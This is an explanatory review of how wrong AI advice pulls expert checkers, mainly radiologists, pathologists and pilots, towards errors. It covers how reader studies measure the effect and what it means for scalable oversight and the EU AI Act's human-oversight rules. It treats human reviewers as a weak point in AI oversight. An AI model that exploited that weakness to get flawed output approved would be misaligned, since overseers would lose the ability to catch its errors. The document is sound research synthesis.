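# How Wrong AI Advice Sways Expert Checkers, and What It Means for Oversight

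## What expert checkers are expected to do

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a person checks a system's output and can reject it before anyone acts on it. Hospitals, regulators and AI developers rely on some version of this. The checker is often a specialist, on the theory that someone who could do the task alone will notice when the system does it badly. Psychologists, and later doctors, have tested that theory since the 1990s by giving people wrong advice and recording what they do.

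Pathologists estimate what percentage of the cells in a stained slice of tissue are tumour cells, and laboratories use the figure to decide whether the sample will support a genetic test. Suppose a pathologist would correctly estimate 30% unaided, but software displays 60% beside the image. The pathologist can approve the software's figure or replace it. If the pathologist approves it, the wrong figure goes into the patient's record with a specialist's signature, and people who use it later have little reason to check it again.

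Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, put 28 trained pathology experts in roughly the position of a checker. The experts estimated tumour-cell percentages on 20 image patches, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's prediction shown. Their estimates improved overall, but some experts who had judged a patch correctly at first changed to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. A few of these reversals may be normal variation between two readings of the same image. Lack of skill doesn't explain the reversals well, because the same experts had already judged those patches correctly.

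### Scalable oversight and its human judge

Developers train language models partly by having people compare answers and pushing the model towards the kind they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model writes a long program with a flaw that no rater sees, training reinforces the flaw along with the rest of the program. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks that are hard to judge unaided.

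Most of these methods give the human some help. A second model may critique the first model's answer, and the human decides whether the objection holds. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Other designs split a large task into pieces small enough for one person to check. In all of them, someone eventually has to recognise whether a piece of AI output is wrong. Sometimes the person must do this unaided, because the piece is small or the person is an expert. Otherwise the person has a machine's help and must also notice when that help is wrong.

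Some safety methods depend less on this assumption. A computer can verify a formal proof without human judgement. Researchers have also trained strong models on human labels for easy tasks, hoping that good behaviour carries over to hard ones, but this still relies on human judgement of the easy tasks. The assumption also matters outside training. A company may send an AI agent's riskier actions to an engineer for approval, which adds safety only if the engineer can tell bad actions from good ones. Alignment researchers have run their own experiments on human judges, but the longer record comes from other professions, beginning with pilots.

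### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in research on cockpits where computers had taken over much of the pilots' monitoring. The bias can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission), as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a display shows a fire warning. It can also lead them to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission), as when a pilot overlooks a gauge in the red because no alarm has sounded.

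*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this work, describes an experiment with 80 students at a simple flight simulator. The students steered with a joystick, reported landmarks on a map and watched four gauges, with 100 events to respond to over eight trials. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events and gave directives that conflicted with the instruments on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always accurate. Even so, students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, about 65%, and missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, about 41%. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of those six events, or 3%.

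Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it, so anyone who looked only at the average would have kept the aid. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, students averaged 83.03 correct responses with it and 71.85 without it. Subtracting these figures from the totals shows that on the 12 events where the aid failed, which were the cases the human check was there to catch, it cut correct responses by more than half, from about 11.8 to about 5.6.

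The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 82% when it was right 94% of the time, so they must have followed it for some reason other than an inflated opinion of its record. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which drew on an interview with Skitka, lists other possible reasons: people take the route of least mental effort, they work less hard when they share a job with a teammate (even a mechanical one), and they treat the computer as an authority. Workload probably matters too. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that people grow complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention, and Skitka's students had to operate a joystick throughout.

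Pilots did no better than the undergraduates earning course credit, who are a weak guide to professionals. In a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, described in Aviation Today, the cockpit display reported an engine fire that had not happened. The experimenters had reminded the pilots before the flight of five other indicators of a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots in computerised cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" confirming cues that had never appeared. An expert's claim to have checked is therefore poor evidence that they did.

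The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of current systems guided by more than 100 experts, lists automation bias among the risks to human autonomy. It finds evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The bias's strength and duration appear to depend on the task, the interface and the user's accountability. The report's main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they held a more favourable view of AI. Annotation requires far less expertise than diagnosis, so the result is only a loose guide to how specialists behave.

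Most of the remedies that Bengio and colleagues list are still proposals. They include giving users accurate expectations of a system, making them think slowly and deliberately, and running "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests its staff for over-reliance. Bengio and colleagues also report a concern that eroded judgement could weaken human oversight of AI in critical sectors, but they call such wider effects highly speculative.

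### Anchoring

In anchoring, the first value or answer a person sees, correct or not, pulls their later judgement towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in 1974. In their best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at an unrelated number and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

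Anchoring might lead the pathologist to reject the software's 60% but write down 45%. A tally of approvals and rejections would count the error as caught, even though the recorded figure is still one and a half times what it should be. Researchers measure this partial movement with the weight of advice, which is the distance from a person's first estimate to their final one, divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. Here it is one half. Some movement is reasonable because a good system's estimate carries information, but bad estimates also move people's answers.

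Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on a machine's advice as one part of automation bias. Anchoring and automation bias overlap only partly, because a doctor can also anchor on a colleague's remark, and automation bias includes errors of omission, in which the machine shows nothing to anchor on.

### Why most of the evidence is medical

To measure how often experts catch wrong advice, a researcher needs willing specialists, cases with known answers, and an AI system that the specialists might plausibly listen to. Medicine is unusually well supplied with all three. Hospitals keep their scans, and a biopsy or a few years of follow-up can settle what a scan showed. Researchers can then run a reader study, in which specialists judge a fixed set of cases, usually medical images, whose correct answers are known. They can also insert wrong advice on purpose and see how it affects each judgement.

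Doctors have good reason to take such advice seriously. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews randomised trials in which AI support helped. In a Swedish mammography trial with 105,934 participants, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients with software that flags suspicious tissue during the procedure and in 40.4% without it. A doctor who ignored these tools on principle would miss disease. The checker therefore has to follow the advice when it is right and resist it when it is wrong, which is harder than distrusting all of it.

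Experts can also fail in the opposite direction, by missing much of the benefit AI could give them. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for the model alone.

The medical evidence is a limited guide to oversight in other fields. Sánchez rates the evidence that wrong advice misleads clinicians below the evidence that good advice helps them, because it comes from smaller studies, simulated readings and designs without the right comparison group. A mammogram is also limited in scope and has a definite answer, unlike an AI agent's week of work on a large program.

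### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, builds the same assumption into law. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text in force. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware that they may come to trust the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the EU or a member state can lift that rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

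Requiring overseers to be aware of the bias is a modest demand. Skitka's students had a warning, had instruments they knew to be accurate and were free to ignore the aid, yet they still followed about two in three of its wrong directives. One student experiment cannot settle how a trained overseer will behave, but it does show that knowing about the bias is different from resisting it, a distinction Article 14 leaves narrow. Regulators will have to decide what counts as effective oversight, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests do not easily fit the requirement. According to the same paper, Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules.

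The European duties have not yet taken effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that Annex III of the Act lists, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. A system already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

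Medical devices belong to the Annex I group, so the 2028 date applies to most of the tools in the medical experiments. That could change, however. *Digital Regulation*, a briefing from the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes a separate Commission proposal under which the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

Three questions that experiments can answer determine whether safety plans and legislators should rely on human checks as much as they do. How much does wrong advice change an expert's judgement? Which experts does it sway most, and under what conditions? Do explanations, confidence scores or a different order of work make experts harder to mislead?

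## How studies measure the pull of wrong advice

To measure how far wrong advice moved an expert, a researcher has to know what the expert would have decided without it. Nobody can observe both decisions at once, because an expert who has seen the advice can no longer judge the case as if they had not. Experiments therefore estimate the missing decision from the same expert's reading of the case on another day, an answer the expert gave a few minutes earlier, or the answers of other experts who got no advice. The choice affects the result, so two studies can report different figures for what looks like the same effect.

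### Setting up a reader study

Researchers begin with cases whose answers they know better than the participants do. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* (Nuutinen and Leskelä, 2023) covers 29 experiments that compared clinicians with and without machine-learning tools. Most took their correct answers from a vote among experienced specialists or from information the participants could not see, such as later patient records. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, a study in the United States and Japan, the answer depended on whether the patient had cancer within two years of the scan.

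Sometimes the standard for what counts as wrong advice is weaker. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested radiologists on brain scans that might show aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Two senior neuroradiologists agreed on the answer for all 20 scans, but only one patient had also had an invasive angiogram, which is more reliable, so for the other 19, "wrong advice" means advice that contradicts the two specialists.

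Researchers can take wrong advice from a real system or invent it. Kim and colleagues searched a clinic's records for scans on which its commercial software had raised a false alarm. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) invented every recommendation they showed to intensive care doctors, and other specialists checked beforehand that the recommendations were believable. A system's own mistakes are more realistic, but they often occur on confusing cases. Most of the false alarms in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study were harmless loops or funnel-shaped widenings of a vessel, which a person might also mistake for an aneurysm. Researchers can plant an invented error on any case, but they may make it too easy to spot. Festor and colleagues used extreme doses as their unsafe advice, and they acknowledge that this could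 exaggerate how often doctors would stop it.

The share of wrong advice matters too. Half of the 20 brain scans carried at least one false alarm, and two of the six patients in the intensive care study had an unsafe recommendation. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave 27 radiologists a wrong suggestion for 12 of 40 mammograms. These shares are high partly because experts have time for only a few cases. A system that erred on one case in fifty would make, on average, less than one error in a set of 40.

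An experiment in which a third of the advice is wrong may understate how readily experts accept a rare error. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, making clinicians even less able to notice when it fails. Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, set the accuracy of a simulated prescribing aid at 70% because earlier research had suggested that less accurate advice would put people on their guard.

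Researchers often begin with correct examples so that participants take the advice seriously. The mammography study opened with ten correct suggestions and the aneurysm study with five. In the intensive care study, the first patient always came with a safe recommendation, and the doctors heard beforehand that the system had done well on past data. These openings stand in for the experience hospital staff would have with a real tool, but they present the tool too favorably because they contain no failures.

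Researchers also control what participants know. Kim and colleagues did not tell participants how many scans contained aneurysms. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read chest X-rays with boxes around suspicious areas. They believed the boxes came from an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, meaning it flagged 80% of diseased cases and left 80% of healthy ones unflagged. The researchers had placed the boxes by hand to match those figures.

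Finally, the way participants record their judgements limits what a study can measure. The readers in the aneurysm study rated each stretch of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present), which captured shifts from certainty to mild suspicion that a yes-or-no question would have missed. In 22 of the 29 experiments that Nuutinen and Leskelä examined, the screen also showed no background information about the patient, so participants had less to weigh against the advice than they would have had in a clinic.

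### The same readers, weeks apart

In a crossover design, every reader judges every case twice, once with the AI and once without. Kim and colleagues divided their scans into two sets. In the first session, each of nine radiologists read one set with the software's marks and the other without them. At least four weeks later, they read each set the other way. Since the same people read the same scans both ways, neither the readers' skill nor the difficulty of the scans can explain an overall difference.

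At the places the software had wrongly flagged, readers who could not see its marks still expressed some suspicion in 34 of 90 readings. With the marks displayed, the number rose to 50. The false alarms had therefore added 16, but someone who had only the aided readings might have blamed the software for all 50.

Readers who judge the same cases twice may remember them the second time. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) reviewed 110 radiology experiments and identified 68 in which memory could have distorted the comparison. The median gap between readings was 14 days. Earlier research cited in the review found that readers recognized cases slightly better than chance after gaps of up to a few days, and had no conscious memory of them after 50 days.

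Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026) designed the study in *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* to make remembering easy. At least a day after reading ten chest X-rays, 33 radiologists saw new images of six of the same patients, mixed with images of six patients they had never seen. They said they remembered 50% of the familiar patients and 20% of the unfamiliar ones. Memory is therefore probably a modest problem after several weeks, although readers may remember difficult cases for longer. Nuutinen and Leskelä point out that a long gap can create another problem, because readers may gain experience or change their diagnostic standards in the meantime.

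Order is easier to control for. If half the readers start with the AI and half without it, practice benefits both conditions equally. Haygood and colleagues found that in 15 of the 68 experiments, every reader saw at least one condition at the same point in the sequence. Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists all worked unaided first, so practice may explain part of their later improvement. The radiologists in the eye-tracking study all had the AI first, so practice would favour their unaided readings.

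An expert's readings of the same image normally vary. In a crossover study, some of that variation will look like an effect of the advice, even if the order of aided and unaided readings is balanced. Another unaided reading of the same cases would show how much.

### A first answer, then the advice

The two judgements can also come minutes apart. In the intensive care study, 38 doctors each examined a mannequin that stood in for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw the AI's recommendation, and then prescribed again. The researchers want the doctors to have their first answers in mind, so memory is not a source of error here. The doctors' standards also have less time to drift.

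Asking for an answer before showing the advice may change how people respond to it. A doctor who has already chosen a dose has worked out reasons for it and may want to appear consistent, so this design may understate the pull of a system that shows its output from the start. It could also overstate the pull, because asking the same question twice suggests that the answer might need to change and gives the doctor another chance to think. A comparison group that answered twice without receiving any advice would separate these effects from the effect of the advice.

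### Separate groups

When researchers randomly assign experts to receive advice or work alone, each expert can judge each case just once, with no earlier answer to remember or defend. Goddard describes a 1995 experiment by Hillson that did this. Half the participants read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with a computer's interpretation attached, and the other half read the same recordings without it. Where the computer was wrong, participants who saw its interpretation made the same error in 55 of 63 readings. Those who did not see it made that error in 40 of 57, so the recordings were hard to read even without the wrong advice.

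This design needs many participants. With only a handful of experts in each group, one group may contain better readers by chance, and that difference can be larger than the effect of the advice. Researchers can reduce the problem by sorting participants by seniority and randomising within each level. Even so, Goddard calculated that an experiment with two groups of doctors would need 72 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as earlier studies had found. Too few doctors responded, so Goddard dropped the plan to compare separate groups with and without time pressure. The experiments that Nuutinen and Leskelä examined mostly had between 2 and 16 participants, and 83% of the experiments put every clinician through both conditions.

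A study that compares separate groups can show that experts given wrong advice erred more often than experts without it, but not which experts would have been right on their own.

### Accuracy and overturned judgements

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of judgements that are correct. Ideally, researchers report it for correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. Without the no-advice figure, wrong advice can look more harmful than it is. Suppose readers get 80% of cases right with correct advice and 30% right with wrong advice, a gap of 50 points. If the wrong advice fell on harder cases, of which the same readers would have got only 55% right unaided, it lowered their accuracy by 25 points. The other 25 points come from the difficulty of those cases and from any help that the correct advice gave on the other cases.

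Dratsch and colleagues mainly compared mammograms with correct suggestions to mammograms with incorrect ones, and that comparison alone does not show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions. Researchers who plant errors can reduce the problem by choosing at random which cases get wrong advice. They can also show half the readers correct advice on a case and the other half wrong advice.

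An overturned correct judgement is a case where the expert first answered correctly, then switched to a wrong answer after seeing the advice. The medical literature calls this a "negative consultation", and Goddard considers it the clearest measure of automation bias. A doctor who was already wrong and then agrees with wrong advice also adds to the error count, but the advice did not change that doctor's mind.

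The rate at which wrong advice overturns correct judgements depends heavily on what researchers divide by. Suppose experts make 100 judgements and get wrong advice on 20 of them. They first get 14 of those 20 right, then switch to the wrong answer on 7. The advice has overturned a correct judgement in 7% of all cases, 35% of the cases with wrong advice, and 50% of the 14 cases where the expert was first right. Someone who wants to know whether experts will stand by a correct judgement needs the last figure, but published rates are usually shares of all cases. Rosbach and colleagues' rate of about 7%, for example, is 38 reversals out of 560 aided judgements, many of which came with good advice.

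For answers on a continuous scale, researchers also have to decide which answers count as correct. Rosbach and colleagues used a cutoff of 25% tumour cells, the share that one method of DNA sequencing requires. If the true share is 40%, a pathologist who changes an estimate from 26% to 24% has overturned a correct judgement, but one who changes it from 40% to 90% has not, because both estimates are above the cutoff.

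### Weight of advice

As a formula, the weight of advice is:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells are tumour cells, sees advice of 70%, and settles on 55%. The pathologist has moved 15 of a possible 30 points, so the weight is 0.5. This move adds 15 points of error if the true figure is 40%, but cuts the error from 30 points to 15 if the true figure is 70%. The weight is the same in both cases because the formula does not include the true figure.

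An expert who gives advice a high weight can be more accurate overall, even if some of the advice is badly wrong. For example, an expert's first estimates might always be 10 points too low, while the software is exactly right on nine cases and 40 points too low on a tenth. If the expert ignores the software, the ten errors add up to 100 points. With a weight of 0.5, nine errors shrink to 5 points each and the tenth grows to 25, for a total of 70. With a weight of 1, the total falls to 40, all of it on the tenth case. Copying the software gives the lowest average error but also the largest single error, which is the kind the human check is meant to catch. To tell whether an expert can catch such errors, researchers have to calculate the weight separately for right and wrong advice.

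In other settings, people typically move about 30% of the way towards outside advice, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. Family doctors who assessed cancer risk with an AI's help moved about 54% of the way on average.

The formula fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. Researchers have to drop those cases, even though agreement with a machine may make an expert more confident in a wrong answer. When the advice is very close to the first estimate, the weight can be large even if the expert moves little. If the first estimate is 40%, the advice is 42% and the final estimate is 45%, the weight is 2.5, although the expert moved only five points.

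Other values outside the range from 0 to 1 reflect real behaviour. A pathologist who starts at 40%, sees advice of 70% and drops to 35% has moved away from the advice, which gives a weight of about −0.17. One who rises to 80% has overshot the advice, which gives a weight of about 1.33. Many researchers replace negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1, which simplifies the statistics but can hide how strongly some people reacted. Rosbach and colleagues instead divided the size of the expert's movement by the sum of that movement and the remaining distance to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the expert moved toward the advice or away from it. The pathologist who dropped to 35% scores 0.125, the same as one who moved slightly toward the advice.

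A gap of weeks between the estimates can also make the advice look more influential than it was. An expert whose first estimate was unusually high will tend to give a lower one the second time, because extreme errors seldom recur. If the software is reasonably accurate, its figure will usually be lower too, so the expert will appear to have moved towards the advice even without seeing it. Weights from crossover studies probably include some of this false movement. Less of it can occur when experts give their first answer only minutes before seeing the advice.

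### The early pooled figures

Papers on automation bias still cite two numbers from Goddard's review, which predates the current generation of AI. The review selected 74 studies from 13,821 papers on aviation, medicine and other fields. Most of the studies found that people did better overall with computer support.

One measure is the percentage of cases in which a correct judgement was overturned, which ranged from 6% to 11% across four medical studies. The lowest rate came from a 1999 study by Friedman, in which doctors who consulted a computer switched to the correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and away from it in 6%. The highest came from a 2006 study by McKibbon, in which doctors looked up answers in electronic sources they chose themselves, which is quite different from receiving a machine's recommendation. Goddard did not pool the four results because none of the studies had a control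 group for this outcome.

Rosbach and colleagues found a rate of 7%, close to this range, and take the similarity as a sign that automation bias is robust across medical settings. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rate calculated over all cases rises with the share of wrong advice, and Goddard notes that very few of the medical studies reported how reliable their systems were.

The other number is a 26% higher risk of a wrong decision under wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues credit it to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, but the calculation is in Goddard's 2012 thesis. It combines four controlled studies, three on electrocardiograms and one on nurses checking drug orders. Participants decided wrongly in 231 of 427 judgements (54%) with the computer's wrong output and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it. After weighting the studies, Goddard found a risk ratio of 1.26, with a 95%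 confidence interval from 1.11 to 1.44.

The 26% is a relative increase, equal to about 12 extra errors per 100 judgements in absolute terms, not the share of experts whom wrong advice misleads. Not all four studies compared advice with no advice. In one, the nurses in the control condition checked handwritten orders instead of computer-generated ones.

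## Medical images read with wrong AI suggestions

Goddard's pooled estimate came from studies of electrocardiograms and drug orders. Researchers have since tested wrong AI advice on mammograms, brain scans, skin lesions and X-rays. The advice did not measurably harm the accuracy of some groups of experts, while other groups got most of the cases with wrong advice wrong. Accuracy was lowest in a mammography experiment.

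### Wrong categories on mammograms

Radiologists give each mammogram they read a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Category 1 means there is nothing to report, and category 2 means a harmless finding. Category 3 means a finding that is probably harmless but calls for an early repeat scan, category 4 means one suspicious enough for a biopsy, and category 5 means cancer is very likely. Doctors rely on the category to decide what to do next, though it is not a diagnosis, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

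Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to categorise 50 mammograms with the help of a simulated AI system made to look like a new product. The software appeared to load and analyse each image, then displayed a suggested category and a heatmap that the radiologist could switch off. Its first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

When the suggestion was correct, experience made almost no difference. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms, moderately experienced ones for 81.3%, and very experienced ones, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, for 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Picking at random from categories 1 to 5 would be right 20% of the time. Out of 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, a typical inexperienced radiologist got two or three right, and a typical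 very experienced one got five or six.

All three groups of radiologists rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they weren't simply copying the AI. The inexperienced radiologists had trouble telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. They accepted 79.7% of the correct suggestions and at most 80.2% of the wrong ones. The 80.2% is the share of mammograms with wrong suggestions that they misread, so it includes any where they rejected the suggestion but picked a different wrong category. Very experienced radiologists accepted 82.3% of the correct suggestions and at most 54.5% of the wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

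Weighted by the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions in the main set, these rates give an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. Copying every suggestion would have given 70%. On this test, checks by the first two groups made the system's output less accurate, and checks by the very experienced group barely improved it.

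Inexperienced radiologists were more prone than experienced ones to follow AI suggestions that overstated the danger in a mammogram. Their average score on the researchers' measure of this bias was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones. They were also less confident in their own ratings, according to *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Low confidence could explain why they deferred to the AI, but following a system that kept disagreeing with them could also have lowered their confidence.

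Nobody read these mammograms unaided, so the gap in accuracy between readings with correct and wrong suggestions overstates the harm by an unknown amount. Every wrong category also counts as one error in the accuracy figures, however serious it is. A radiologist who moves a harmless finding from category 2 to 3 brings a woman back for a scan she didn't need, while one who moves a cancer from 4 to 2 may delay treatment.

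The simulation makes it even harder to apply the results to a clinic. Because the researchers invented the wrong categories, some may have been assigned to images that most radiologists would otherwise have read correctly. Sánchez also points out that the readings had no consequences for patients and that systems in clinical use err far less often than 12 times in 40.

The AI's error rate greatly affects the total harm. For every 100 mammograms in the main set, inexperienced radiologists put about 24 in the wrong category after a wrong AI suggestion. If a system were wrong on 2% of mammograms and the same radiologists responded the same way, the figure would be below 2 per 100. But they might be less wary of such rare errors.

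Jessie Gommers, who studies AI in breast screening at Radboud University Medical Center, argues in RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* that radiologists have a relatively low risk of receiving wrong information because AI often reads mammograms as well as they do. This is a good reason not to expect Dratsch and colleagues' error rates in a hospital. But a system as good as a radiologist still misses cancers, and we can infer little from her argument about how a radiologist will treat a wrong suggestion.

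Radiologists can also resist wrong advice when they categorise an image but follow it when they decide what to do. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists saw breast images with wrong risk estimates from a language model. Their accuracy in assigning BI-RADS categories fell by an amount that could have been chance, but their recommendations for the patient became significantly worse. When trainees had chosen the correct category, they still changed the recommendation to match the wrong estimate in 19.4% of cases. They chose the wrong category but the right recommendation in 4.3% of evaluations. Researchers who record only the category would miss some of this harm.

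### Cancers that commercial software missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used real mistakes made by a commercial AI system. Ten readers from the United Kingdom's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with Lunit, software that marks suspicious regions and scores each from 0 to 100. The display showed every region that scored 10 or more.

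The set included 26 cancers that the software had found and 14 that it had missed. It also included 14 healthy women for whom the software had raised a false alarm and 6 for whom it had not. The researchers determined the correct answers from pathology results or three years of follow-up.

On the 14 cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided (10 cancers) and 39% with the software (five or six). Unlike Dratsch and colleagues' figures, these include a baseline of unaided reading, which shows that the same readers could find most of these cancers without the software.

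The readers did better on the false alarms with the software than without it. Median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, equivalent to correctly clearing five or six of the 14 healthy women instead of three. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms, on which the software had marked three regions with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall when they read it without the software's marks, but only two did when they could see them.

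Both results could occur if the software made readers less willing to recall a woman for a spot it left unmarked. They would then drop correct suspicions about the missed cancers and mistaken suspicions about the healthy women, even though the software had raised a false alarm elsewhere in the healthy women's images. Low scores could have a similar effect. A reader already worried about a spot may find a score of 10 out of 100 reassuring, which would make the "false alarm" fairly good advice.

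It is also easier to check a mark than to notice that one is missing. Readers can often dismiss a harmless marked region within seconds, but to find an unmarked cancer they must search the whole image as carefully as they would without the software. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, worried in an editorial quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) that even experienced radiologists who are used to a reliable system might overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine.

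Unaided readers had already recalled about 11 of the 14 healthy women in this experiment, so the false alarms could overturn only about three correct judgements per reader. Recall may have been so high because two-thirds of the women in the set had cancer, and because images that fool software probably look suspicious to people too. By comparison, radiologists recalled about 2% of all women in the Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews. A false alarm on a mammogram that a radiologist would normally clear might have a different effect.

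#### Eye movements

Eye tracking showed only small changes. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the software and 0.47 without it, or about 13 pauses instead of 14 over a 30-second reading. On the false alarms, the average pause shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Taib and colleagues, as quoted by Hall, interpret the lower fixation rate as a sign that readers searched less when the software failed to highlight the right area, and so left cancers undetected.

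A 6% drop in the rate of fixations seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. The average may hide a larger change in where readers looked. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes an earlier eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues, in which radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at the areas it had flagged and less at the rest of the breast. Taib's readers may also have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. An average over the whole image cannot distinguish between these explanations.

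#### The fixed order of the two rounds

All ten readers worked first without the software and then with it. Practice and memory would normally improve a second reading, so they are unlikely to explain why the readers missed more cancers, though they may explain some of the improvement in clearing healthy women. A change in caution is harder to rule out. If the readers had become less willing to recall women by the second round, for reasons unrelated to the software, they would have produced the same pattern of results, missing more cancers and clearing more healthy women.

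The eye tracking is some evidence against a general change in how the readers worked. Taib and colleagues report that gaze shifted only on cases where the software was wrong. Readers who had become quicker or less cautious overall should have behaved differently on the other cases too. This evidence is weak, because readers can become more reluctant to recall women without moving their eyes differently. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested one company's software and that the readers had little experience with AI.

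#### Whether to accept more false alarms

Taib and colleagues recommend that companies focus on reducing missed cancers, because human readers may dismiss false alarms. They also want companies to avoid adding marks, since the median reading time was 34 seconds with four or more marks and 25 seconds with none. These aims conflict if a company only lowers the score at which its software marks a region, because that adds marks. To meet both aims, companies would have to make the software better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

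Some evidence suggests that readers can dismiss an AI's false alarms. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) examined second readers, who decide after a first reader has given an opinion. When that opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of deciding correctly if it came from an AI instead of a human. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because the AI had lower specificity at the chosen threshold and the second readers did not correct its mistakes often enough to make up for the additional false alarms.

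Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers measure as automation bias in the other experiments may therefore be the ordinary influence of a second opinion.

### False alarms on brain scans

Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study also tested false alarms that the software had actually produced, and it balanced the order of aided and unaided readings. Its results depended heavily on experience. Without the software's marks, inexperienced radiologists rated 19 of 30 falsely flagged places as certainly clear, moderately experienced ones 18, and very experienced ones 19. With the marks displayed, the count fell to 7 for the inexperienced group and 14 for the moderately experienced group, but stayed at 19 for the very experienced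 group. Of the 16 additional suspicious ratings in the study, 12 came from the three trainees in the inexperienced group and none from the three most experienced readers.

The trainees also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the falsely flagged places with the software, compared with 9 without it. They were no more likely to recommend an invasive angiogram, which carries its own risks. With the software, they found every real aneurysm, up from 69% without it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though that difference could be due to chance. We would expect this pattern if trainees accepted nearly every mark, true or false.

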